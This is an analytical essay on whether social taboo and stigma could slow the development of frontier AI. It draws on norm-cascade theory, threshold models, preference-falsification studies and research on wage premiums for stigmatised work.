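# Social taboo and stigma as a restraint on building a technology

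## What taboo and stigma are, and why they matter for AI

Taboo and stigma are informal restraints on what people do. Someone who takes a job that the neighbours think shameful may break no law and earn a good wage, but still lose friends and opportunities. Scholars have used taboo and stigma to explain why governments and companies did not build or use certain technologies, such as poison gas and human cloning. The question is whether moral disgrace can stop people from building something they could build and would profit from.

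People who fear frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) have a particular reason to ask whether taboo and stigma can restrain a technology. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about such systems had too quickly dismissed the option of not building them. Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, went further and urged humanity not to build AI that surpasses people at cognitive tasks in general. He cited as precedents human cloning, changes to the DNA that children inherit, eugenics and advanced bioweapons, all of which people either declined to develop or stopped advancing. How well these precedents apply to AI depends on why people stopped. If cloning lacked customers or a weapon was useless,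 these cases are weak evidence that people would give up a technology that works and sells.

### Norm, stigma and taboo

A social norm is an informal rule of behaviour in a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to approve of following it. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. By contrast, lighting a cigarette in company without asking used to be unremarkable but is now unacceptable, and smokers who refrain do so because of what the others in the room would think. Nobody can amend a norm the way a legislature amends a statute, which makes it difficult to create one on purpose.

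Stigma here means a mark of moral disgrace that lowers the standing of anyone linked to an activity. Sociologists use the word more broadly. Erving Goffman, whose 1963 account is the classic one, called a stigma an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", and Clair's *Stigma* (2018) lists skin colour, deafness, mental illness and a criminal record among the examples. Bruce Link and Jo Phelan later defined stigma as four processes occurring together: people label a difference, attach a stereotype to it, separate those who bear the label from "us", and then lower their status and discriminate against them. An employer goes through most of these processes when they see a conviction on an application form, assume the applicant is dishonest and hire someone else.

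Power is also central to Link and Phelan's account of stigma, and this part applies poorly to technology. Most research on stigma concerns people with little power, who lose jobs, health or housing because others look down on them. A stigma on building AI would have to fall on rich companies and sought-after engineers, who can defend themselves.

A taboo is a prohibition so widely felt that breaking it, or openly weighing its costs and benefits, brings condemnation. The part about weighing draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he, Kristel and colleagues studied "taboo trade-offs", in which someone puts a money value on a thing that the community treats as beyond price. They expected most Americans to accept a price on a house or a gardener's services and to reject one on a baby or a human organ, and their experiments found moral outrage at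 taboo trade-offs. They also predicted anger at people who merely tolerate such thinking in others. In a well-known example that the Prindle Institute retells, a hospital administrator must choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. People condemn an administrator who takes the money, and they are also willing to punish one who chooses the boy after long deliberation. However, Tetlock and colleagues cautioned that people's actual choices may contradict their claim that a value has no price.

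By this standard, building superintelligence is not taboo. Aguirre observed that several major companies had openly set out to build general-purpose AI at or above human level. Governments and investors discuss its costs and benefits as they would a railway's.

### What the disgrace attaches to

Disgrace can attach to using a technology, possessing it or researching it, or to the people who build it. A taboo on one of these may not cover the others. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes a taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons, which rests on a "bright line", a boundary simple enough for everyone to see when someone has crossed it. Yet the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their weapons pending disarmament, and those states prepare to use them. This use taboo leaves research, production and possession open, whereas a building taboo would forbid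 developing or making the technology at all.

Aguirre fears that people would lose control of superintelligent systems soon after creating them. If he is right, a taboo on misusing these systems, but not on building them, would come too late.

Research can carry a stigma while the technology is still hypothetical. Grace thinks stigma has clearly slowed the scientific study of human intelligence, though she is unsure what the world has missed of economic value as a result. The stigma can also spread to people. *Tetlock and Taboo* quotes a passage in which Tetlock says one mark of a taboo, in the original Polynesian sense, is that it can contaminate "anyone or anything associated with" a violation. An engineer or investor can therefore come under suspicion for a product that does not yet exist.

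### Law, price, difficulty and fear

Stigma is only one of the restraints on behaviour. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig identified four: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, meaning the physical and technical features of the surroundings. *What things regulate?* quotes his remark that the four are "distinct, yet they are plainly interdependent". A statute, a lack of customers, or a high failure rate might stop a clinic from offering to clone human beings. Stigma would stop it if the doctors refused because their colleagues would shun them, even if the law, the market and the biology would all let them proceed.

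Fear of retaliation can also restrain the use of weapons. A government may decide not to use a bomb because its enemy has one too, even if it sees nothing shameful in using it. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo has reinforced this kind of deterrence and has also restrained leaders where deterrence did not operate.

The interdependence that Lessig mentions makes it harder to separate the effects of stigma from those of law and price. Voters who find a practice disgraceful ask for a law against it, and other people then take the law as confirmation that they are right. A shunned field also pays more for staff and capital, so part of the effect of stigma appears as a financial cost.

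### Grace's argument

Many people think of technology as a path the world must follow. Grace relates this attitude to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", the idea that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. She replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies".

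Some technologies go unbuilt because nobody has a reason to build them, such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads. Grace argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy the world, nobody has a reason to build it either, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to do so. She grants that the people in charge may doubt the danger, or may value a chance at scientific success more than a portion of the future. So she turns to technologies that she guesses are very valuable, but that people have pursued or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics.

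Grace's list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans, as well as nuclear, biological and "maybe chemical" weapons. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths worldwide every year. The early researchers on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and later ruled out certain experiments. Many countries have held back from genetically modifying humans without any explicit agreement to do so, although Grace thinks the technology would make them more competitive. When someone in China edited the genes of babies, the state imprisoned him.

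Grace's list is long, but it is weak evidence about stigma because several entries have other possible explanations. A regulator stopped the vaccine trials, and vaccines were not considered shameful. Nuclear energy has to compete on price, and Grace adds that the weapons may not be useful. Cloning and the study of intelligence look more like cases of moral disgrace, but she offers the entries as guesses and does not develop them into case studies.

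In her example of penicillin, a valuable technology sat idle for a decade with no moral objection to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. That seems right, but it also means that a delay in developing a valuable technology is not enough to show that a taboo held it back.

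She then argues that people can collectively hold back from something without a treaty or a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it and people know this. Some people probably think bestiality is moral, but they would risk huge stigma by practising it. People who find Victorian clothes better-looking than modern ones still don't wear them in the street, because it is "not done". She says political correctness spreads because advocates shame those who breach the norm and others join in for fear of being shamed themselves, so the norm could persist with very few sincere believers. She expects readers to find these examples odd, but a more serious difficulty is that none of them involves giving up a fortune.

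AI offers a fortune, and rivals may take it if one party declines. Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's objection that a campaign against AI progress would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, leaving reckless developers to go ahead. She replies with a game in which two players each decide whether to build, and anyone who builds loses one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a lone builder takes ten units from the other player, so each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Now suppose that if either player builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything, which is ten units each. A lone builder then expects to lose one unit, while two players who both abstain lose nothing. If the other player builds, a player expects to lose ten units by abstaining and six by building. Each player now wants to do whatever the other does,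 so a norm could settle which choice they both make, since a norm consists largely of expectations about what others will do.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 50 per cent chance of ruin. If that chance is *p* instead, a lone builder in this game expects 9 − 20*p* units, which is positive whenever *p* is below 45 per cent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. A builder who believed that would expect to gain seven or eight units, and disgrace would have to cancel at least that gain to change the decision. Grace says that her payoffs are made up and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. Still, the calculation suggests that stigma would have to be strongest against builders who do not share the fear behind it.

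Grace's proposal to "agitate for stigmatization of risky actions" is on a list of ways to slow AI that also includes demonstrations of risk, science fiction and opinion pieces. She expects that if people broadly condemned AI progress, the condemnation would affect job choices, company policies and national laws. The public would not need to understand the technology for this to happen, since people have seriously impaired genetic engineering simply by disliking it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, expected attempts to slow research through regulation to fail because everyone likes the jobs and cures that research brings. He also expected such attempts to turn AI researchers against the people who worry about safety. Grace answers that many of those researchers share the worry. That is a better defence of asking for caution than of shaming, which people resent even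 when they half agree. Her own conclusion is a tentative guess that some slowing would be good.

### Three questions for every case

A forgone technology is one that people could have built and someone wanted, but that people pursued much more slowly than they could have, or not at all. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects similar cases, in which an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. Such a case is evidence for the power of stigma only if the technology was feasible, someone wanted it enough to pay for it, and people would have pursued it without the stigma.

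Prototypes and solutions to neighbouring problems can be evidence that a technology is feasible, and buyers' budgets can be evidence of demand. Even so, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people looking back tend to assume that whatever went unbuilt could never have worked. His examples include the physicist Edward Teller's unbuilt bomb, which was planned to be 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

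Whether people would have gone ahead without the stigma is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Historians have to infer it from cases in which several causes favoured the same outcome. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of technological delay or restraint, many of which still need analysis, and their apparent causes vary widely. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Conflicts of interest within the state elite ended the French hovertrain project. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to the more masculine image of the petrol engine, but weak batteries would be enough to explain it. Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure behind the decision in only "a few cases",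 and even these motives include more than moral disgrace.

Stated motives are also not enough to establish whether stigma caused the restraint. A government that abandons a weapon of little military use has every reason to say it acted on moral grounds, and a company that fears for its reputation may prefer to talk about costs.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and rival explanations fit that record. CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* explains that some scholars see a "tradition" based on prudent worry about setting a precedent, while others see a taboo based on moral inhibition. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that recent research muddles even the prudential explanation by treating the drawbacks of using the weapons and the credibility of threats to use them as a single cause.

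Tannenwald tries to separate the explanations by looking at who wanted the prohibition and when it appeared. The US government resisted efforts to ban the use of nuclear weapons, while a popular movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb pressed for restraint. By her account, a tentative taboo began to emerge before the superpowers reached a strategic stalemate in the 1960s, so the stalemate cannot have been its original cause.

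## How a taboo forms, holds and breaks

In Tannenwald's account, the nuclear taboo began with campaigners and states without nuclear weapons. Many prohibitions start with outsiders like these. A shocking event or a campaign gives a few people a reason to condemn a practice in public, and others join them as condemnation becomes safer or more respectable. If enough people join, silence begins to look like approval, and people who had kept quiet condemn the practice too. Later generations learn the prohibition at home, at work or from the law, and seldom ask what it is for. The process often stalls, and it can do so at any stage.

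Campaigners cite shocking events for decades afterwards. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that opponents of nuclear power still bring up the Fukushima accident. Opponents of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. These events may have caused the hostility, or they may only be the most memorable evidence for people who were hostile anyway. No one can be sure which lesson the public will draw from such an event. The Chernobyl disaster was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as an argument for having no reactors.

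### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges through "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong ideas about proper conduct who try to persuade governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

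Norm entrepreneurs, the people who campaign for a new norm, often have to break accepted standards of behaviour because those are the standards they are trying to change. Suffragettes broke windows, went on hunger strike and refused to pay taxes. Norm entrepreneurs also have to find the right words. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called it "female circumcision".

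Once enough governments have accepted a norm, others adopt it for different reasons than the first ones did. They face diplomatic praise or censure, sometimes with sanctions, and their leaders want to belong, to look legitimate to their own citizens and to think well of themselves. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, all of them under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including states where nobody at home was pressing for it. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

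In both cases the cascade began when about a third of the world's states had accepted the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink say it rarely begins earlier. This pattern comes from past cases, and they admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. It also matters which states join. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than that of a state that produced none. The cascade went ahead even though the United States refused to sign. A land-mine ban still does good if one large country stays out, but if Aguirre is right about superintelligence, a taboo on building it might do very little good in that situation.

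After a cascade, people may internalise the norm, complying almost automatically and no longer debating it. Few people now discuss whether slavery is useful, for example. Much of this internalisation happens through professions, since a medical school teaches its students what to value as well as how to operate. Laws and treaties also help by specifying what counts as a violation and who should respond, and they can come before or after the cascade.

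Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest looking for excuses as a way to detect a norm before anyone obeys it. The United States, for example, kept using land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why. Many campaigns never get even this far. Many of the people who had campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful temperance movement, but it never reached a tipping point.

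### Why cascades are hard to predict

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how a cascade could work among individuals in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the share of others who must act before that person joins them. His main example was a riot, but the model also fits public condemnation. The first person to denounce a colleague's research may start a feud, but the risk is very small once dozens of others have denounced it.

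Let *r*(*t*) be the share of a group that has acted by time *t*, and let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *r*. Everyone whose threshold is no higher than *r*(*t*) will have acted by the next step, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process settles where *r* = *F*(*r*), because at that point nobody who is still waiting has seen enough others act.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. *F*(0.01), the share of people willing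 to riot when 1% already are, is now only 0.01, so the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the average threshold rose only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The result also holds when thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rose to roughly 12.2, the number of rioters in a crowd of 100 stayed at about six or fewer, then jumped to nearly 100. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 per cent contain one person who will start and nobody who will follow a single rioter. So just over half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, although all the crowds come from the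 same population.

A poll of average opinion therefore cannot show how close a society is to mass condemnation of a technology. Two countries with nearly the same views could end up with opposite norms, and a campaign may fail because it lacks a few people whose participation would have drawn in others. Granovetter himself warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does.

Friends can influence a person's decision more than strangers do. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd where 48 out of 100 people have acted. If everyone counts equally, the person stays out. But if 20 of the people in the crowd are friends, 15 of them have acted, and each friend counts double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. Similarly, an engineer may ignore strangers who condemn an employer but give way when a few close colleagues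 condemn it.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) later found that cascades are less fragile than the model implies. When they added a little randomness to individual behaviour, small differences in the make-up of a group mattered less and the outcome became more predictable. One person acting on impulse can bridge a gap in thresholds that would otherwise stop the cascade. But this finding does not give campaigners a way to measure thresholds beforehand, and people may not know their own.

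### How large a minority it takes

In the threshold model, people wait for others, so a minority that refuses to wait could in principle move everyone else. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large that minority has to be. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and each typed a name for the same picture of a face. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name.

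The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of players, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players adopted the new name. One group where the new name failed had only one fewer confederate than a group where it succeeded. In the researchers' model, where players choose the name most likely to earn a reward based on the rounds they remember, the tipping point for large populations was 24.3 per cent.

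Centola and colleagues wrote that 25 per cent "is not expected to be a universal value", and other work supports their caution. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) lists earlier estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), Iacopini, Petri and colleagues modelled people meeting in groups instead of pairs and found that a very small minority can sometimes be enough. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a similar naming game among AI language models, in which only a larger minority could overturn a name that the models were already inclined towards.

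The greater difficulty is that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what the face was called. Once the other players had switched names, a player earned more by switching too. A company that gives up a profitable product loses the profit even if every competitor gives it up too. Players also met each other at random, whereas engineers and investors mostly meet people like themselves. Nor was anyone paying for a campaign in favour of the old name. Centola and colleagues did simulate people who were biased towards the established convention, and a minority still prevailed, though it had to be slightly larger. That is some reassurance, but a simulated preference for a name is weak evidence of how people would act if their salaries depended on the technology.

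### Hidden opinions

People can join a cascade out of fear as well as conviction, as in Grace's example of political correctness. She also thought that AI safety circles had something close to a taboo on discussing whether to slow AI down. If she was right, a taboo can protect a technology from its critics as well as hold it back.

People can impose the pressure to conform on themselves. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied laboratory societies whose members gradually came to prefer a new norm but were penalised for departing from what others did. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a society would abandon the old norm. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that had become harmful survived. *Social tipping points and forecasting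 norm change*, the researchers' VoxEU article, notes that it is difficult to know at any given time whether a norm still reflects what people think.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view that one does not privately hold, for fear of social punishment. He used it to explain why the collapse of an authoritarian regime surprises everyone. People risk punishment for opposing the regime, so nobody can see how many of its supporters are sincere. A taboo can collapse in the same way. It may seem to have everyone's support until a few people defy it without being punished, and others learn that they were not alone in privately disagreeing with it. Where people admire a technology, the same fear can hide moral doubts about it.

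Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tried to measure preference falsification behind the taboo on chemical weapons. They distinguished sincere opponents from insincere ones, who privately support using the weapons but will not admit it. Both give the same answer to a direct question, so the researchers used list experiments. In the standard version, researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group reads a list of harmless statements, and the other reads the same list with the sensitive statement added. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on any single one. The gap between the groups' averages shows how common the sensitive view is. If the first group agreed with 2 statements on average and the second with 2.25, about 25 per cent of respondents would hold that view.

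Three such experiments on the American public indicated that 10 to 17 per cent of people falsify their preferences when asked directly about using chemical weapons. According to a summary of the work by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), about 15 per cent hide their support and about 10 per cent state it openly. Roughly a quarter of Americans would therefore accept the use of these weapons in war.

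On these figures, a direct poll would find about 90 per cent of Americans withholding support, but the true share is nearer 75 per cent. The taboo is weaker than it looks, though a large majority still held to it when they could have dissented in secret. It also silences people who do not believe in it. Supporters total about a quarter, like Centola's committed minority, but most of them will not admit their view to a pollster, whereas Centola's confederates never wavered.

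Even sincere opposition may not rest on moral grounds, since some people back a norm against a weapon for strategic reasons, as Blair and colleagues acknowledge. The public's views may also differ from those of the generals and presidents who would give the order, and whose past decisions about gas are on record.

### Trade-offs and bright lines

A fully internalised taboo keeps people from weighing up whether to break it, and the outrage that Tetlock found at taboo trade-offs helps to protect it. This protection weakens when a choice sets one sacred value against another, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off. For example, people respect a hospital administrator for deliberating at length over which of two children to save when only one can be saved. In research that Blair and colleagues cite, people were more willing to break a weapons taboo if doing so would save the lives of their own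 country's soldiers.

Anyone who wants to defeat a taboo therefore has reason to talk about lives rather than profits. Defending AI as a source of medical cures does this, whether or not the speaker has taboos in mind. It turns a choice between safety and money into a choice between one group of lives and another, which people can weigh openly without disgrace.

Bright lines make people less likely to start weighing the costs and benefits of a violation. If armies were allowed to use a little gas, every commander would have to decide how much was a little, and could always argue for slightly more. A complete ban leaves no amount to argue about. A bright line also makes violations easier to condemn. Some people will speak out only if others do, and when the breach is obvious, they can expect others to have seen it too. If the offence is a matter of degree, some onlookers will think it acceptable,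 and people who are waiting for others to speak will keep waiting. Finnemore and Sikkink report that, for related reasons, several scholars expect clear and specific norms to work better than complex ones.

The American public seems to judge weapons by category. *Too Brutal for War* describes a survey experiment that varied a military strike's weapon type, expected civilian casualties and effectiveness. Respondents ranked the weapons in a clear order, based on quick judgements about the type itself, and made notable trade-offs as a result.

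Scholars disagree about whether a clear prohibition has to match the harm a technology does. Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others, and that their association with poison, which was already forbidden, helped sustain the ban. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink put more weight on the content of the norm, arguing that prohibitions spread most easily across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to injury is short. Price's later work on land mines, where campaigners used graphic pictures of injuries, lends their view some support.

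Frontier AI is a difficult case on either view. The causal chain from training a model to an injury is long, and much of it is still conjecture. There is also no obvious line to defend. AI Impacts observes that a nuclear power plant soon becomes recognisable during construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. "Do not build superintelligence" is a simple rule, but observers would have to agree on which machine had crossed the line, preferably before it was switched on.

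### A taboo that broke

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Even so, climate scientists and activist groups effectively prevented research on it. The opposition helped to sustain itself, because critics objected to experiments partly on the grounds that nobody had shown the technology was safe, and showing that would have required research.

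AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo on geoengineering research, and reports that the number of papers on the subject had grown by more than a factor of 20 two years later. It takes that figure from a 2014 survey of the literature by Paul Oldham and colleagues. Other accounts usually credit the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate who argued for such research in a 2006 essay. The increase may mostly show how little anyone had published before, since a factor of 20 could be a rise from two papers to forty. Some of the papers would probably have appeared anyway, because alarm about the climate was also growing.

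Still, the change was as fast as the threshold model would predict if many researchers had been interested but unwilling to go first. AI Impacts stresses that scientific communities are small and that prestigious members have great influence. When a prestigious scientist takes up a disreputable subject, junior colleagues can cite the precedent and risk much less by following.

The taboo on geoengineering has only partly broken. Publishing on the subject became more acceptable, but small advocacy groups have still stopped outdoor experiments, and AI Impacts reports that only a minority of climate scientists support research. AI Impacts doubts that researchers could now make AI a forbidden topic, as climate scientists once did with geoengineering, because the field is no longer young and many people have already built careers in it.

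## How stigma reaches the people, money and suppliers behind a technology

Climate scientists could hold back geoengineering research because their field was small and its members depended on each other's good opinion. Frontier AI companies depend on many more people, including engineers, investors, chip makers and landlords. In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that this makes the companies vulnerable to stigma. He was writing for a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy on the chances that someone would develop, by 2043, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. He thought most forecasters concentrated on the technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep flowing in. Miller expected anger over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and killings with hacked machines to grow into a worldwide movement that treated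 AI research as evil, and he thought such a movement could slow AI more than a formal moratorium would.

### Miller's four chokepoints

A chokepoint is a resource, such as talent or capital, whose loss would slow a technology. Miller discussed talent, funding, suppliers and law.

In his argument about talent, Miller distinguished a career that loses some glamour from one that people think is evil. If the public came to see AI researchers as it sees arms dealers, he wrote, friends and relatives would shun them and landlords would turn them away. Researchers would then leave for computer games, cybersecurity or cryptocurrency, where they could earn well without disgrace. This assumes that they care more about what others think of them than about the work. Miller believed they do because AI researchers are used to admiration, whereas people who study the genetics of behaviour or differences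 in intelligence have faced hostility for decades and have learned to put up with it.

Miller argued that investors would leave too, because many of them already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling. He thought the stigma would spread from an AI laboratory to its parent company, whose share price would fall until it closed or sold the laboratory. He accepted that a few contrarians might buy the cheap shares, but warned that they could lose heavily if the stigma lasted. This pressure works only if there are too few willing investors to replace those who leave.

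Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, offices, bank accounts and legal advice would also come under suspicion. Miller expected those sensitive to the backlash to withdraw. This would restrain AI companies only if the suppliers valued their reputations above the companies' business and no competitor was ready to replace them.

Miller thought legislators seldom agree to restrict something the public does not already condemn. Once the public condemns it, laws pass more easily, prosecutors look for existing offences that fit, such as reckless endangerment, and neighbours and colleagues report violators. He thought AI probably could not be regulated worldwide unless it was stigmatized worldwide, in China as well as the United States.

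Tobacco, gambling, weapons and payday lending companies have been stigmatized for years, so researchers can study how much stigma has harmed them. The stigma they face is milder than the kind Miller had in mind, so the results may understate the effects of stronger stigma.

### Extra pay for work that people think immoral

Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned a great deal, and he put this down partly to the discredit of performing for money. If public opinion changed, he predicted, more people would apply and the pay would fall. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turned this idea into a simple model. A worker takes a job if

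*w* − *c* − *θm* ≥ *u*,

where *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the effort, *m* is how immoral people think the job is, *θ* is how much this particular worker minds doing immoral work, and *u* is what the worker could get elsewhere. The lowest wage the worker will accept is therefore *u* + *c* + *θm*. An employer in a disgraced industry has to pay more, unless it can find enough workers whose *θ* is close to zero.

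The researchers first studied wages in Switzerland. They asked 177 students to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral, and compared the ratings with the hourly wages that employees reported in a national survey between 2010 and 2016. After adjusting for age, experience, managerial duties and other differences, they found that wages were 14.8 per cent higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). Because they had picked these industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with 50 industries picked by assistants who didn't know the research question. The premium was then 7.4 per cent using students' ratings and 9.1 per cent using ratings from a broader sample of the Swiss public.

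Weapons manufacture, tobacco wholesaling and lending had some of the worst ratings, but such industries may pay well for other reasons. To rule those out, Schneider and colleagues set up a laboratory labour market in which 240 people, in groups of six, bid for work as advisers over 15 rounds. In some groups, advisers had to recommend a harmless option to a client. In others, they had to recommend the one option out of ten that left the client with nothing and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria, while assuring the client that it would save the most children. Everyone in a group could see the others' photographs and employment records. The wage for harmless advice settled near 2.90 francs a round, and dishonest advice paid about 2.60 francs more on average. The gap widened over the rounds, even though people who refused the work could see others earning the higher wage.

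A student who gives up a few francs might not give up a career, so the Swiss wages are a better guide to the size of the premium, while the experiment is better evidence of its cause. Employers have noticed the problem too. Schneider and colleagues cite a report that Facebook struggled to recruit top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited users' data. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International have told shareholders that their image makes recruitment difficult, though both companies, like Facebook, are still in business.

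### Those who mind least stay

In this model, an employer only has to pay enough to attract the most reluctant worker it needs, and anyone more scrupulous goes elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 engineers can do a certain job, and the extra pay they would want for doing something shameful is spread evenly from nothing to 100,000 dollars a year. A company that needs 900 of them must offer about 90,000 dollars extra, while one that needs only 100 can hire the least troubled for about 10,000 dollars extra, even though the engineers' average opinion is the same. Stigma therefore raises wages more in an industry that needs most of the qualified people than in one that needs a few. An AI laboratory that depends on a few hundred exceptional researchers could be in either position, depending on how many people can do the work.

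Schneider and colleagues observed this sorting directly. Before the labour market opened, each participant played a game in which lying paid but could harm others, and the researchers classed those who lied for gain as less scrupulous. In the market for dishonest advice, the less scrupulous asked for work in about 91 per cent of rounds, compared with about 62 per cent for the others. Almost everyone asked for work when the advice was harmless.

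In a second experiment with 354 participants, the scrupulous applied for a harmful job in about 79 per cent of rounds, compared with 97 per cent for the others, even though they could have reduced the harm slightly by taking it. The job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. Four jobs were available every round, and computer players took any that people refused, so refusing did nothing to reduce the harm. Workers could reduce it by giving up 0.2 francs, which the computer players never did, so someone who cared only about results should have wanted the job. It paid about half a franc more than a harmless one. One participant left the session and gave up the earnings, despite knowing that this would not change the final donations.

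If disgrace has the same effect on AI companies, they may lose the employees most likely to insist on caution. In the harmful job and a matching beneficial one combined, scrupulous workers chose the kinder but costlier option in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for less scrupulous workers. To the researchers' surprise, people doing the harmful job chose the kinder option 17 percentage points more often than people doing the beneficial one, perhaps because they were earning more or wanted to make amends. Those who stay in a disgraced industry may therefore be more careful than their reputation suggests, though a single laboratory result is little reason to rely on them.

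Workers who stay also find ways to protect their self-respect. In 1999 the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner wrote about "dirty work", meaning jobs that society regards as physically, socially or morally tainted. They argued that stigma can draw colleagues into a strong occupational culture, whose members give the work a more honourable purpose, focus on the parts nobody objects to, and discount outsiders' opinions. A lawyer who defends violent criminals can describe the job as protecting everyone's right to a fair trial, and an AI researcher who hopes to cure diseases has a justification at least as good. Miller's thick-skinned intelligence researchers fit this account, but they weaken his case, because AI researchers could learn the same defences once their most sensitive colleagues had left.

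### What disgrace adds to the cost of capital

If many investors refuse to own a company, its shares have to be cheap enough to attract the others. Those who buy them get the same profits for a lower price and so earn a higher return. The return investors require is the company's cost of capital, and a project unlikely to earn that much is not worth funding.

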